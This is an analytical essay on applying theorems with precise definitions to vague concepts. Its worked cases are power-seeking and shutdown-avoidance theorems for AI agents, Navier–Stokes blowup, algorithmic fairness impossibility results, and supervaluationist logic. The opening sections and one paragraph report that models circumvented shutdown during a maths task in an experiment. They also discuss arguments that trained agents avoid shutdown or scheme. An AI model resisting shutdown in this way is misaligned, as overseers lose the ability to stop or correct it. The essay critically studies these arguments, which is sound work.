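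Say the reward is 10 for shutdown and 1 for a workshop where the agent can stay indefinitely. In this model, the agent collects the shutdown reward once but the workshop reward at every step. With a discount rate of 0.8, staying in the workshop is worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ..., or 5. Shutdown is worth 10, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, shutdown is worth 1 and the workshop is worth 50, so the agent avoids shutdown. The general proof works the same way. If an agent prefers shutdown, shutdown must have a higher reward than the recurrent state, and the swap moves that higher reward to the recurrent state, where the agent can collect it repeatedly.

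If there are n suitable recurrent states, each goal that favours shutdown has n swapped versions that don't. So at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or at least 90 per cent when n is 9. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training selects one of the compatible goals at random, and conclude that the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

Although the paper's title mentions power-seeking, the theorem uses no definition of power, and its conclusion concerns only shutdown. Applying it to power requires the further premise that avoiding shutdown is a way of seeking power. The paper also uses "shutdown" in a different sense from Turner and colleagues, whose agent keeps collecting the shutdown state's reward forever. This difference affects which swaps of rewards reverse the agent's preference for shutdown. Suppose, in Turner and colleagues' sense, that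 shutdown gives a reward of 10 at every step, and another state gives 9 but can be visited only every second step, with no reward in between. Shutdown has the higher average reward, 10 against 4.5, and still does after the two rewards are swapped, 9 against 5. The count of n would therefore have to leave out states like this one. It isn't obvious which sense better fits the ordinary idea of switching a machine off, since people don't usually think of a machine as being rewarded for it.

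Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions: the agent learns a goal, training picks that goal at random from the goals compatible with training, there are finitely many states and actions, rewards are never negative, the discount rate is high, and no state from training is reachable from the new situation. They no longer assume that the agent pursues the reward its designers used, but they still assume that it acts optimally for whatever goal it learned. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the result as moving the idealisation from optimality to training-compatibility without removing it.

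### Sorting the objections

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised these theorems in several papers. He thinks they matter because of a well-known argument that AI systems might permanently disempower humanity. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) says that to support this argument, the theorems would have to show that a wide range of agents would probably seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. He calls it "premise shifting" when a theorem establishes something weaker or different, such as that agents tend to keep their options open.

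Premise shifting is mostly a problem with the definition. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that an agent with more power in the formal sense is better placed to achieve its goals, which might include helping humanity or saving the whales. Even if we grant all the model's other assumptions, including that the agent is optimal, sees everything and is equally likely to have any permutation of the rewards, we learn nothing about what happens to other people, because the definition of power doesn't mention them. Turner and colleagues concede that they don't yet understand when or why seeking power in their sense would disempower anyone else. They conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but they don't prove it.

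Thorstad also argues that agents have many goals. Money would help him with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. This is a good reply to the informal argument that whatever is useful will be pursued. It is weaker against the theorems, where the reward function already covers everything the agent cares about. A scrupulous agent's reward function assigns low reward to robbery, and the theorems apply to that function as they do to any other. The remaining objection is that the permutations of this function, some of which assign high reward to robbery, may be very unlikely.

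That is the most important objection to the assumptions, and Thorstad makes it in several forms. In the 2024 paper he objects that the theorems leave out the judgement of designers, who don't choose rewards blindly, and any moral understanding the agent may have. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* he imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a permutation that favours robbery, but it isn't luck that he lacks those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes would multiply the permutations that favour crime, but it wouldn't make him much more likely to commit one.

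His Dreamland example shows how much the conclusion depends on how a modeller divides the world into states. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of connected states that the agent can't leave, in each of which it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, most permutations now favour going there, and by the reasoning of Turner and colleagues, agents would tend to go and count sheep. Perhaps they would, in which case the danger has an easy solution. More plausibly, a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are nearly alike and value them about equally. If so, the number of states isn't a guide to what the agent would do, in Dreamland or anywhere else.

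The same idea can be part of a definition or a separate assumption. In the theorem of Turner and colleagues, counting permutations is part of what "tends to" means, and they say in a footnote that some permutations may be more likely than others. Krakovna and Kramar turn this idea into an explicit assumption that training picks goals at random. Their approach is better for judging the theorem, because whether training makes some goals more likely than others is a question about training, which experiments on real systems can help answer but studying the word "tends" cannot.

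The evidence mostly favours the critics of the assumption that every goal consistent with the training is equally likely. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of an unattended albino snake. You may never have met one, but you know not to steal it, because you have learnt about theft and about snakes. Trained systems also learn general features of situations, so one that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Under the assumption, though, a goal that favours stealing the albino snake would be just as probable as one that favours leaving it alone.

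Alex Turner, the lead author of the original theorem, has come to a similar view. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, counts both of his papers on the subject among irrelevant counting arguments, and regrets the thousands of hours he spent proving such theorems. He mainly criticises a different argument, that training will probably produce AI systems that secretly scheme against people because more of the possible goals would lead to scheming, but he describes the same mistake. He quotes an example about neural networks that learn to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible sums, and researchers trained the networks on 992 of them. The networks generalise to new sums, even though almost every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong, so someone counting functions would wrongly predict that the networks would fail.

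Turner also objects to the assumption about optimal policies. He argues that reward in training adjusts a system's behaviour and needn't become something the system tries to maximise. He has since agreed with a critic that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided, though he still believes we can learn something from the theorems about systems that plan with an internal measure of value. The mathematics would then stay the same but describe those systems instead of optimal policies.

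A conclusion can be true for other reasons even if an assumption used to prove it is false. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all since superseded, circumvented the shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. Telling them to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. So some models resisted shutdown. But they had been told to finish a task, which explains most of this behaviour without assuming that their goals were chosen at random. Their sensitivity to instructions also suggests that their behaviour depended on much more than the number of states they could reach.

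The theorems do support the more modest conclusion that an agent with no survival instinct can still do better by staying on, because most of what it could be rewarded for happens while it is running. This conclusion requires no claim about which goals are likely. Turner and colleagues were partly using it to answer critics who thought that people would worry about machines resisting shutdown only if they projected human instincts onto them.

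### Fewer assumptions and a different definition

One response to the critics is to prove a theorem with weaker assumptions. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, does this and also replaces the definition of power. His agent moves through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events, and ends at one of finitely many outcomes. He drops the assumption that the agent maximises a sum of rewards over time and lets it value the outcomes in any way, as long as it maximises expected utility.

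Each position in the tree makes available a set of lotteries, which are assignments of probabilities to outcomes. On Tarsney's simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery that the other offers and at least one more. He proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position, but not certain to, because it may want only what both positions offer. On a stricter definition, the larger set has to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction, so that whatever the agent wants, the more powerful position gives it a better chance of getting it. The agent then chooses the more powerful position with probability 1.

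The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has warned that if we define power so that it is bound to be useful, the claim that agents will want it becomes uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his results also cover what agents will risk for power. On the stricter definition, any agent with preferences will accept some small risk of a bad outcome for the chance of more power. But he admits that real choices rarely satisfy either definition, because almost every action closes off some option that another would have left open.

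He therefore tries looser definitions, which measure only how wide an agent's influence is, not which particular outcomes it can influence. One of them still makes power strictly more likely to be chosen, but it leaves many positions unranked. Tarsney proves that this is unavoidable. For example, suppose a draw from four tickets will decide which of four cities a group visits, and you may either remove one city's ticket or add two tickets for a city of your choice. If you dislike one city and are equally happy with the other three, removing its ticket guarantees a good trip, while adding tickets leaves a one-in-six chance of a bad one. If you want to go to one city and don't care about the rest, removing a ticket gives you a one-in-three chance of going there, while adding two gives you a one-in-two chance. Unless we know more about what people want, neither choice gives more power in a sense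 that would predict what they do.

This incompleteness comes from the concept of power, and a more realistic model of the agent wouldn't remove it. It matters less for an agent that might gain near-total power, since being able to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty is attractive whatever the agent wants. But even total power needn't be power over people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could have chosen any topping just by asking. Each has absolute power without anyone having lost power.

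The new theorem's assumptions are only partly an improvement. Tarsney still treats every permutation of an agent's utilities as equally likely, to represent complete ignorance of its goals. He acknowledges that he hasn't argued that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. Thorstad's old lady example is therefore as much of a problem for this theorem as it was for the earlier ones.

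### The Navier–Stokes problem

The same two lists help with a problem from mathematics that seemed unrelated to vague words like "power". The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. Caltech's *Pushing the Boundaries of Fluid Equations* states the question informally as whether the equations always simulate fluids in a way that makes sense or sometimes break down. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to a precise version. One could win by proving that, with no outside force, a flow that starts smooth stays smooth forever, or by finding a smooth starting flow that breaks down. For a breakdown, the official wording also allowed a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

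On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations can blow up, producing infinite speeds, under such a force, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*. This settled the official problem. But many mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up by itself, and the proof didn't answer that, because the blow-up might have depended on a cleverly chosen force. The proof checker could not detect this limitation, because it only confirmed the statement it was given, which included the force.

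The gap was in the assumptions, because "blow up" meant the same thing in both questions and only the conditions differed. Mathematicians could therefore close it with another theorem, and they soon did. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof of blowup with no outside force, also with a computer-checkable version, as Terence Tao recounted that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*.

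The definition of breakdown is also open to question. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026) distinguishes flows that stay smooth, flows that develop a singularity but have only one possible continuation, and flows that have several possible continuations after a singularity. The Clay problem separates the smooth flows from the rest. The mathematician Olga Ladyzhenskaya cared more about whether the equations determine a single future. For someone who agrees with her, the equations haven't broken down in the sense that matters if their solutions blow up but can continue in only one way. A proof of blowup, with or without a force, doesn't by itself show whether there is only one continuation.

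## Checking whether the definition is too broad or too narrow for the theorem

A definition that is broader or narrower than the ordinary concept can still support a conclusion about that concept, depending on what the theorem says. Suppose we're studying carbon monoxide poisoning from gas heaters, and we define a "poisonous" heater as one that releases any carbon monoxide into the room. This is too broad, since a trace of the gas harms nobody. But if an engineer proves that no heater of a new design releases any, then none of them can poison anyone. If the engineer instead proves that every heater of an old design releases some, it doesn't follow that every one of them can poison people, because some may release only a trace.

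Let C again be the ordinary concept and F the definition. Suppose the theorem is that no system of a certain design is F. If everything that is C is also F, then no system of that design is C, because any that were C would also be F, contradicting the theorem. Suppose instead the theorem is that every system of the design is F. If everything that is F is also C, then every system of that design is C.

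An impossibility result shows that no possible system meets the precise definition F. It carries over to the vague concept C if F is necessary for C, since any system that was C would also have to be F. An existence result shows that at least one system is F, and that system is also C if F is sufficient for C.

We don't need to find the boundary of C to use either rule. For example, we can see that poisoning someone takes some carbon monoxide without knowing how much. The rules also need to hold only for the systems the theorem covers. If the theorem is about heaters without flues, it doesn't matter that a heater with a cracked flue might send all its carbon monoxide into the flat upstairs and none into its own room.

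### When the concept appears twice

Some theorems have the form "if this, then that". If the vague concept C appears only in the "if" part, the precise definition F has to be necessary for C, so that everything that is C is also F and the theorem applies to it. If C appears only in the "then" part, F has to be sufficient for C. If C appears in both parts, F has to be both necessary and sufficient, so F and C must agree on every case the theorem covers.

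For example, suppose a heater is safe if it keeps the carbon monoxide in a standard room below a certain limit. We define "safe" more narrowly, as releasing nothing into the room, and prove that if two heaters are safe, running them together is safe. The proof is correct, but the result doesn't hold for the original concept. Two heaters that each bring the gas to 60 per cent of the limit are safe separately but exceed the limit together. A definition that is too broad can fail in the same way. If "safe" means releasing no chlorine, we can again prove that two safe heaters are safe together, but they may still exceed the carbon monoxide limit. One way to avoid both problems is to use a necessary condition for safety in the "if" part of the theorem and a sufficient one in the "then" part. Logicians use a similar pair of conditions to argue about computability.

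### Undecidability

A property is decidable if some mechanical procedure gives the right yes-or-no answer in every case, and undecidable if no procedure does. If F is undecidable, C may still be decidable, whether C is narrower or broader than F. For example, no procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether the program will eventually stop. But a procedure can check the narrower property of being a program that consists of a single instruction to stop, and the broader property of being a program at all.

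Whether a proof about the formal definition F also holds for the vague concept C depends on which cases the proof uses. A typical proof of undecidability constructs, for each program, a system that is F if and only if the program stops. If F and C agree on all these systems, C is undecidable too, since a procedure for deciding C could be used to decide which programs stop. A proof that some formal version of corrigibility (roughly, an AI system's openness to correction) is undecidable therefore shows something about corrigibility in the ordinary sense only if the two agree on the systems the proof constructs.

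| What the theorem proves | When it carries over to C |
|---|---|
| No system of this design is F | Everything that is C is F |
| Every system of this design is F | Everything that is F is C |
| Nothing can be F | F is necessary for C |
| Something is F | F is sufficient for C |
| If the parts are F, the whole is F | F and C agree on all the cases covered |
| F is undecidable | F and C agree on the cases that the proof constructs |

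### Three conditions on a risk score

The impossibility results about fairness show how much can depend on these rules. They became prominent because of COMPAS, an algorithm that some US courts use to score how likely defendants are to reoffend. As Smola and Smola (2026) recount in *The Pokémon Theorem*, the news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that COMPAS labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a score meant the same thing for both groups, because Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended equally often.

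Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, turned the two sides' ideas of fairness into three conditions:

1. Calibration within groups: among the people in each group who receive a given score, the fraction who reoffend equals that score.
2. Balance for the negative class: people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
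3. Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if it is possible to predict perfectly who will reoffend or the groups have equal base rates, meaning the same fraction of each group reoffends.

Suppose that 50 of the 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in another. A court's algorithm gives a score of 0.6 to 80 people in the first group and 20 in the second, and 0.1 to everyone else. The scores are calibrated, because in each group 60 per cent of the people who score 0.6 reoffend, as do 10 per cent of those who score 0.1. But the people who don't reoffend have an average score of 0.42 in the first group and 0.15 in the second. For those who do, the averages are 0.58 and 0.40.

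Changing the scores won't solve the problem. Calibration forces the scores in each group to add up to the number of people who reoffend, here 50 and 20. Let x be the average score of those who don't reoffend and y the average of those who do. The two balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so

50x + 50y = 50 and 80x + 20y = 20.

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions. Giving everyone the base rate as a score would then meet all three conditions, although Kleinberg and colleagues admit that this wouldn't be very informative.

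Asking only for approximate equality doesn't help much. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

### What would make fairness impossible

For this impossibility result to show that no score can be fair outside the two exceptions, each of the three conditions must be necessary for fairness. The conditions don't need to be sufficient.

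The theorem applies to fairness only if fairness requires all three conditions, because imperfect scores can satisfy any two of them. Giving everyone in both groups a score of 0.3 satisfies the two balance conditions but not calibration. Other scores satisfy calibration and balance for the negative class but not balance for the positive class. Suppose the algorithm identifies some people with certainty and gives them 0 or 1. It gives 0.5 to the uncertain people, 20 in the first group and 32 in the second, and half of them reoffend in each group. People who don't reoffend then average 0.1 in both groups, while those who do average 0.9 in the first and 0.6 in the second. Someone who thinks fairness doesn't require balance for the positive class can accept the theorem and still call this score fair.

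Kleinberg and colleagues concluded more cautiously that almost any risk score is in principle open to natural objections that it is biased. Others went further, and in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) the philosopher Brian Hedden quotes one scholar's conclusion that "There is no such thing as an unbiased program." Hedden thinks the theorem instead gives us a reason to ask which of the conditions fairness requires.

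### Coins in two rooms

A single fair prediction method that violates a condition is enough to show that the condition isn't necessary for fairness. Hedden constructs one with coins. Each person receives a random coin, labelled with its chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. An algorithm predicts whose coins will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5 and tails if it is below.

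Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the share of coins that land heads in each group exactly equals the number on their label.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
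| Average score of people who get tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| Wrong predictions for people who get tails | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Wrong predictions for people who get heads | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Correct predictions of heads | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The algorithm violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden collected from the literature, including both balance conditions, equal error rates and equal shares of correct positive predictions. It satisfies only calibration within groups, since in each room 75 per cent of the people with a score of 0.75 get heads, and likewise for the other scores. Yet the algorithm doesn't treat anyone worse because of their room. It ignores the rooms and uses the only relevant fact, the label on each person's coin, and no other method would predict better.

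The results differ because most coins in room A are clear cases, while those in room B are close to even. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel had already introduced this kind of problem to the debate about algorithms in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). The base rates are equal here, so the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues allows a score that meets all three conditions. One could give everyone 0.5, but it is hard to see how ignoring the labels would be fairer to anybody.

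If the coin algorithm is perfectly fair, then violating a balance condition doesn't make it unfair at all. Hedden uses this point to answer people who say that such a violation always makes a score somewhat unfair, even if other considerations outweigh it. He accepts that a violation can be evidence of unfairness, for example evidence that an algorithm secretly relies on race.

The example is consistent with calibration being necessary for fairness but doesn't prove it. Hedden argues separately that if a score of 0.6 means a higher risk for one group than for another, the same score is different evidence depending on a person's group, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. But he notes a difficulty when the coins have no labels and we know only that every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B a 0.3 chance. Calibration within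 each room then requires basing the score on the room. If fairness also required ignoring people's groups, fairness would be impossible here, and Hedden would sooner give up that requirement than calibration.

### People and coins

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that the example tells us little about the usual kind of prediction. We can toss one coin many times to find its chance of landing heads, but a court can't release one defendant many times to find out how often he reoffends, so it has to use data about other people. They imagine a claim that whales must be blue to be healthy. A healthy red whale of one type refutes the claim about whales in general, but whales of another type might still need to be blue to be healthy. Similarly, balance might be necessary for fair predictions that rely on data about other people, even if it isn't necessary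 for those that use only a person's own data.

This reply is logically sound, because the theorem would still rule out fair scores for courts if the conditions were necessary for scores of that kind to be fair. Viganò and colleagues also explain why the kind of prediction might matter. Many philosophers hold that we should treat people as individuals, so judging a defendant by what similar people did needs a justification. Perhaps preventing crime justifies it only if the harm from mistakes falls proportionately on different groups, and perhaps equal error rates make it proportionate. But they present this as a possibility and don't claim to know which criterion fairness requires. Their reply weakens Hedden's case against the balance conditions, but anyone who concludes that fair scores are impossible still needs an argument that the conditions are necessary.

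Hedden has another example that makes such an argument harder to find. Suppose defendants are randomly assigned to two rooms, and any well-calibrated algorithm is used to predict whether they will reoffend. By chance, one room may contain more of the clear cases, and the algorithm will then violate the balance conditions between the rooms. Other parts of the system may be unfair, but the algorithm still treats no one unfairly because of their room, even if it learned from data about other people. A defender of the balance conditions could reply that they apply only to groups with a history of oppression, such as races, but would then have to explain why that history makes equal averages necessary.

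Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart object to a different feature of the coins in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (2024). They point out that the coin algorithm uses each person's true chance, whereas nobody knows the true chance that a particular defendant will reoffend, if there is such a thing. They suspect this makes the example different in kind from the problems the criteria address, but they leave the detailed argument for another occasion.

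### Changing the criteria

Another response is to revise the conditions until they are compatible. *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* (Beigang, 2023) does this by modifying equalized odds, which requires equal error rates in both groups, and predictive parity, which requires positive predictions to be correct equally often in both. The modifications use matching, a statistical method that compares people from different groups who are otherwise alike.

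In the earlier example, suppose the court's algorithm gives a score of 0.6 to people with a previous arrest and 0.1 to everyone else. To match the groups, we compare 20 people with a previous arrest and 20 without one from each group. We can expect 14 of the 40 people in each matched group to reoffend. People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who don't. The matched groups have equal base rates, so the theorem's exception for equal base rates applies. If fairness requires the criteria to hold only for matched groups, the theorem doesn't show that fairness is impossible.

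This makes it very important which characteristics we match on. If the police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, matching people by previous arrests could hide an unfairness we want to find. In Hedden's example, exact matching by coin label leaves nothing to compare, because no label appears in both rooms.

Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, applied matching to 8,732 COMPAS records from Florida. They added the racial gaps in true and false positive rates, then subtracted the gap in how often positive predictions came true. If matching had removed the conflict, the result would have been close to zero. It was 0.37 for all the records and 0.11 for 1,000 pairs with the same sex, age, number of previous convictions and charge. Matching also reduced the gap in false positive rates from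 22 percentage points to 8, with the rate still higher for Black defendants. Matching therefore reduced the conflict but didn't remove it. The pairs may have differed in ways the data didn't record, and some records appeared up to seven times, so the test can't show whether perfect matching would remove the conflict.

One can also replace calibration with a weaker condition, which is easier to accept as a requirement of fairness but makes an impossibility result harder to prove. For example, we might require only that a given score correspond to the same risk in both groups, even if the score isn't equal to that risk. Hedden suggests that fairness may require no more than this. However, Smola and Smola prove that the conflict remains if the scores of people who reoffend must have the same distribution in both groups, not just the same average, and likewise for people who don't. When base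 rates differ, a score that meets these conditions must perfectly separate the people who reoffend from those who don't.

Nielsen and Stewart consider a much weaker condition they call Spanning, which requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores in the group. Suppose two of three people in one group will reoffend, and two of four in another. An algorithm gives a score of 1 to one of the two who will reoffend in each group, and 0 to everyone else. The base rates are two-thirds and one-half, which both lie between 0 and 1, so the scores satisfy Spanning. They also satisfy equalized odds, which requires equal error rates, because in each group the algorithm misses half of the people who reoffend and wrongly flags nobody. So an imperfect score can satisfy both conditions even when the base rates differ.

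This is an existence result, so unless the two conditions are together sufficient for fairness, it doesn't show that fair scores are possible. Nielsen and Stewart don't claim that they are sufficient. They show that if fairness requires both conditions, a conflict between the two doesn't make it impossible. The same caution applies to *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, in which Defrance and De Bie identify the largest sets of common fairness definitions that a yes-or-no classifier can satisfy at once.

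### Later impossibility results

Other theorems use different conditions, and each theorem needs its own argument that its conditions are necessary for fairness. In *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017), Thomas Miconi considers three measures for yes-or-no predictions: equal error rates, equal chances that a prediction is correct, and equal ratios of predicted to actual cases. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, an algorithm can equalise at most one. Because any two conflict, this result needs fewer premises than the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, but the coin algorithm violates all three measures.

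In *Yet another impossibility theorem in algorithmic fairness* (2023), Beigang proved a further result using counterfactual fairness, which requires that an algorithm would have made the same prediction about a person if they had belonged to the other group. In some realistic circumstances, any algorithm that meets this condition violates both equalized odds and predictive parity. Beigang concludes that we must give up one of four plausible assumptions about fairness. Hedden's example may help us choose which one, because the coin algorithm satisfies counterfactual fairness (moving someone to the other room wouldn't change the label on their coin) but violates the other two criteria.

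Kleinberg and colleagues' impossibility result assumes that each person either reoffends or doesn't. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that the conflict between fairness criteria can disappear for outcomes that vary by degree, such as income, because disparities at different levels can cancel out. Proving the impossibility for these outcomes requires extra assumptions about how predictions and group membership vary with the outcome.

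How we measure a disparity matters too. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves limits on the ratio between two groups' risks, but most work uses the difference. Error rates of 1 and 2 per cent have a ratio of two but differ by one percentage point, so someone who cares about the difference might find them acceptable.

The most sweeping result is the Pokémon theorem. Smola and Smola consider criteria that compare the average of some function of people's features in two groups. They prove that if the groups' features have different distributions, an algorithm that satisfies every criterion on a finite list will always violate another one. The proof represents the difference between the groups as an arrow and each criterion as a direction. A criterion doesn't detect the difference if its direction is at right angles to the arrow, but a criterion in the arrow's own direction always does.

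Smola and Smola conclude that no finite checklist can certify an algorithm as fair. This follows only if fairness requires the criterion that the algorithm violates, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. Suppose two groups of loan applicants have the same average income and debt but different average heights. Comparing heights reveals a difference between the groups, but a bank that ignores height isn't being unfair to the shorter one. Similarly, Hedden's rooms contain different mixtures of coins, so the theorem guarantees that some criterion will detect a difference between them, even though nobody there has been treated unfairly.

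## Testing the theorem under every acceptable way of making the word precise

We judge whether a definition is too broad or too narrow by comparing it with the ordinary word, but a vague word may have no single boundary to compare it with. Defining a heap as at least 1,000 grains is too broad if heaps start at 2,000 grains and too narrow if they start at 500. Supervaluationists ask whether a claim is true under every acceptable boundary, rather than choosing one, and we can ask the same about a theorem.

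### What the proof establishes

Let T be a set of background principles that are true under every acceptable way of making "heap" precise. T can include statements about heaps, such as "one grain is not a heap", as well as arithmetic and other facts that don't depend on the word. Let δ be the stipulated definition, here "a heap is a pile of at least 1,000 grains". What a proof establishes about heaps in the ordinary sense depends on whether it requires δ as a premise.

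If the proof uses only T, the theorem is super-true, meaning that it is true on every admissible precisification. Everything in T is true on each of them. Each also gives "heap" a sharp boundary, so ordinary logic applies and every step of the proof preserves truth.

If the proof needs δ as well, the argument works only for precisifications on which δ is true. When δ is admissible, there is at least one, which puts the boundary at 1,000. The theorem is true on that precisification, so it isn't super-false, but the proof doesn't show whether it is true on any others.

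If a proof depends on an inadmissible definition δ, we can't conclude from it that the theorem holds for the ordinary word. For example, if we define a heap as at least two grains, we can prove equally well that a million grains are a heap, which is super-true, and that three grains are a heap, which is super-false.

A proof can use δ without depending on what is wrong with it. For example, defining a heap as at least two grains implies that adding a grain to a heap leaves a heap. This result is super-true, even though two grains are far too few for a heap, and the same proof would work for any other minimum.

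### A procedure, and the heap again

To judge a theorem, then, one has to find out how much of the definition its proof needs.

1. Mark each line of the proof that appeals to the definition.
2. Next to it, write the weakest property of the definition that would justify the line.
3. Ask whether this property holds on every admissible precisification. It does if it is a clear case, such as "one grain is not a heap", or a penumbral connection, such as "anything that has more grains than a heap and is otherwise like it is a heap".
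4. If every property passes, the theorem is super-true. If one fails and nothing weaker will do, ask whether the definition as a whole is admissible.

The last step concerns the whole definition because properties that are acceptable separately may not be acceptable together. For example, some acceptable cutoffs for "heap" are at most 1,000 grains and some are at least 2,000, but no cutoff is both.

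Suppose the admissible cuts are the 2,000 whole numbers from 501 to 2,500, and all the piles have the same shape. Now consider three consequences of setting the minimum at 1,000.

The first claim is that adding a grain to a heap leaves a heap. If we define a heap as a pile of at least 1,000 grains, the proof is that such a pile still has at least 1,000 after we add one. The same proof works for any other minimum. Every acceptable way of making "heap" precise sets a minimum, since otherwise some pile that isn't a heap would have more grains than one that is. The claim therefore holds for the ordinary word too.

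The claim that 999 grains are not a heap doesn't carry over to the vague concept. Its proof needs the minimum to be above 999, which is true on the cuts from 1,000 to 2,500 but false on those from 501 to 999. Because the definition is admissible, we learn only that the claim isn't super-false.

The third claim is that some number of grains is the smallest heap. We could prove it by pointing to 1,000, but that proof needs the whole definition. We can also prove it from just two clear cases, so it is super-true. One grain isn't a heap and a million grains are, so if we count up from one, some number must be the first to make a heap. But no claim that names the number is super-true. "The smallest heap has 1,000 grains" is true on only one cut out of 2,000, and the same goes for every other candidate.

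| Claim | What its proof needs | Cuts on which it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a grain to a heap leaves a heap | Heaps have a minimum size | 2,000 of 2,000 |
| Some number of grains is the smallest heap | One grain is not a heap, and a million grains are | 2,000 of 2,000 |
| If we divide 10,000 grains between two piles, one is a heap | 5,000 grains or more are a heap | 2,000 of 2,000 |
| 999 grains are not a heap | The minimum is above 999 | 1,501 of 2,000 |
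| If we divide 1,999 grains between two piles, one is a heap | 1,000 grains or more are a heap | 500 of 2,000 |
| The smallest heap has 1,000 grains | The minimum is exactly 1,000 | 1 of 2,000 |

Fine also uses the existence of a smallest heap to answer the sorites. The argument assumes that taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. This is false on every admissible cut, though the number of grains at which it fails differs from cut to cut. Fine suspected that people accept the assumption partly because any particular number would seem arbitrary. He pointed out that this has nothing to do with vagueness, since it seems just as arbitrary that one particular straw should break a camel's back.

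The same procedure works for theorems about power. As we saw with the traveller at the junction, the claim that agents with random goals tend to choose the option with more power is true under Tarsney's simplest definition of power but not under the one Turner and colleagues use. If both definitions are admissible, the claim is neither super-true nor super-false, so anyone who repeats it should say which definition they mean.

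### Making related words precise together

Most theorems contain several vague words. Fine's example of a blob on the border between pink and red shows why we can't make them precise one at a time. Suppose the blob is also a borderline case of "small". Then "the blob is pink", "the blob is red" and "the blob is small" are each unsettled. "The blob is pink and small" is unsettled too, but "the blob is pink and red" is false. This difference must come from how the words relate to each other.

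This was Fine's main argument against theories that give borderline sentences a third truth value and calculate the value of "A and B" from the values of A and B. No such calculation can give the two sentences about the blob different values. Links of this kind also connect less closely related words. Fine suggested that if we decide sociology is a science, we must say the same of psychology. He compared a language to a balloon, where each part pulls the others into shape as it expands.

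A researcher who ignores such links can prove absurdities from definitions that are acceptable separately. Suppose one engineer calls a heater safe if it injures fewer than 2 in every 10,000 users a year, and another calls a heater dangerous if it injures more than 1 in 10,000. Each definition may be reasonable, but together they imply that a heater that injures 1.5 in 10,000 is both safe and dangerous. "Some dangerous heaters are safe" is super-false, so the pair of definitions must be inadmissible. In the derivation above, δ therefore has to stand for all the definitions that a proof uses, taken together.

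### What "definitely" does to the rules of proof

Supervaluationism keeps classical logic for sentences like those in the table. A sentence is "definitely" true if it is true on every admissible precisification. Once the language contains the word "definitely", supervaluationism has to give up part of classical logic, at least on the most popular account of what makes an argument valid.

Varzi compares several accounts of validity, of which global and local validity matter most here. An argument is globally valid if its conclusion must be super-true (true on every precisification) whenever its premises are. It is locally valid if, on each precisification, the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. The argument "These 1,500 grains are a heap, so they are definitely a heap" is globally valid, because if the premise were true on every precisification, the conclusion would be too.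 But it isn't locally valid. If the cutoff for a heap is 1,000 grains, these grains are a heap but not definitely a heap, because they fall short of a cutoff of 2,000.

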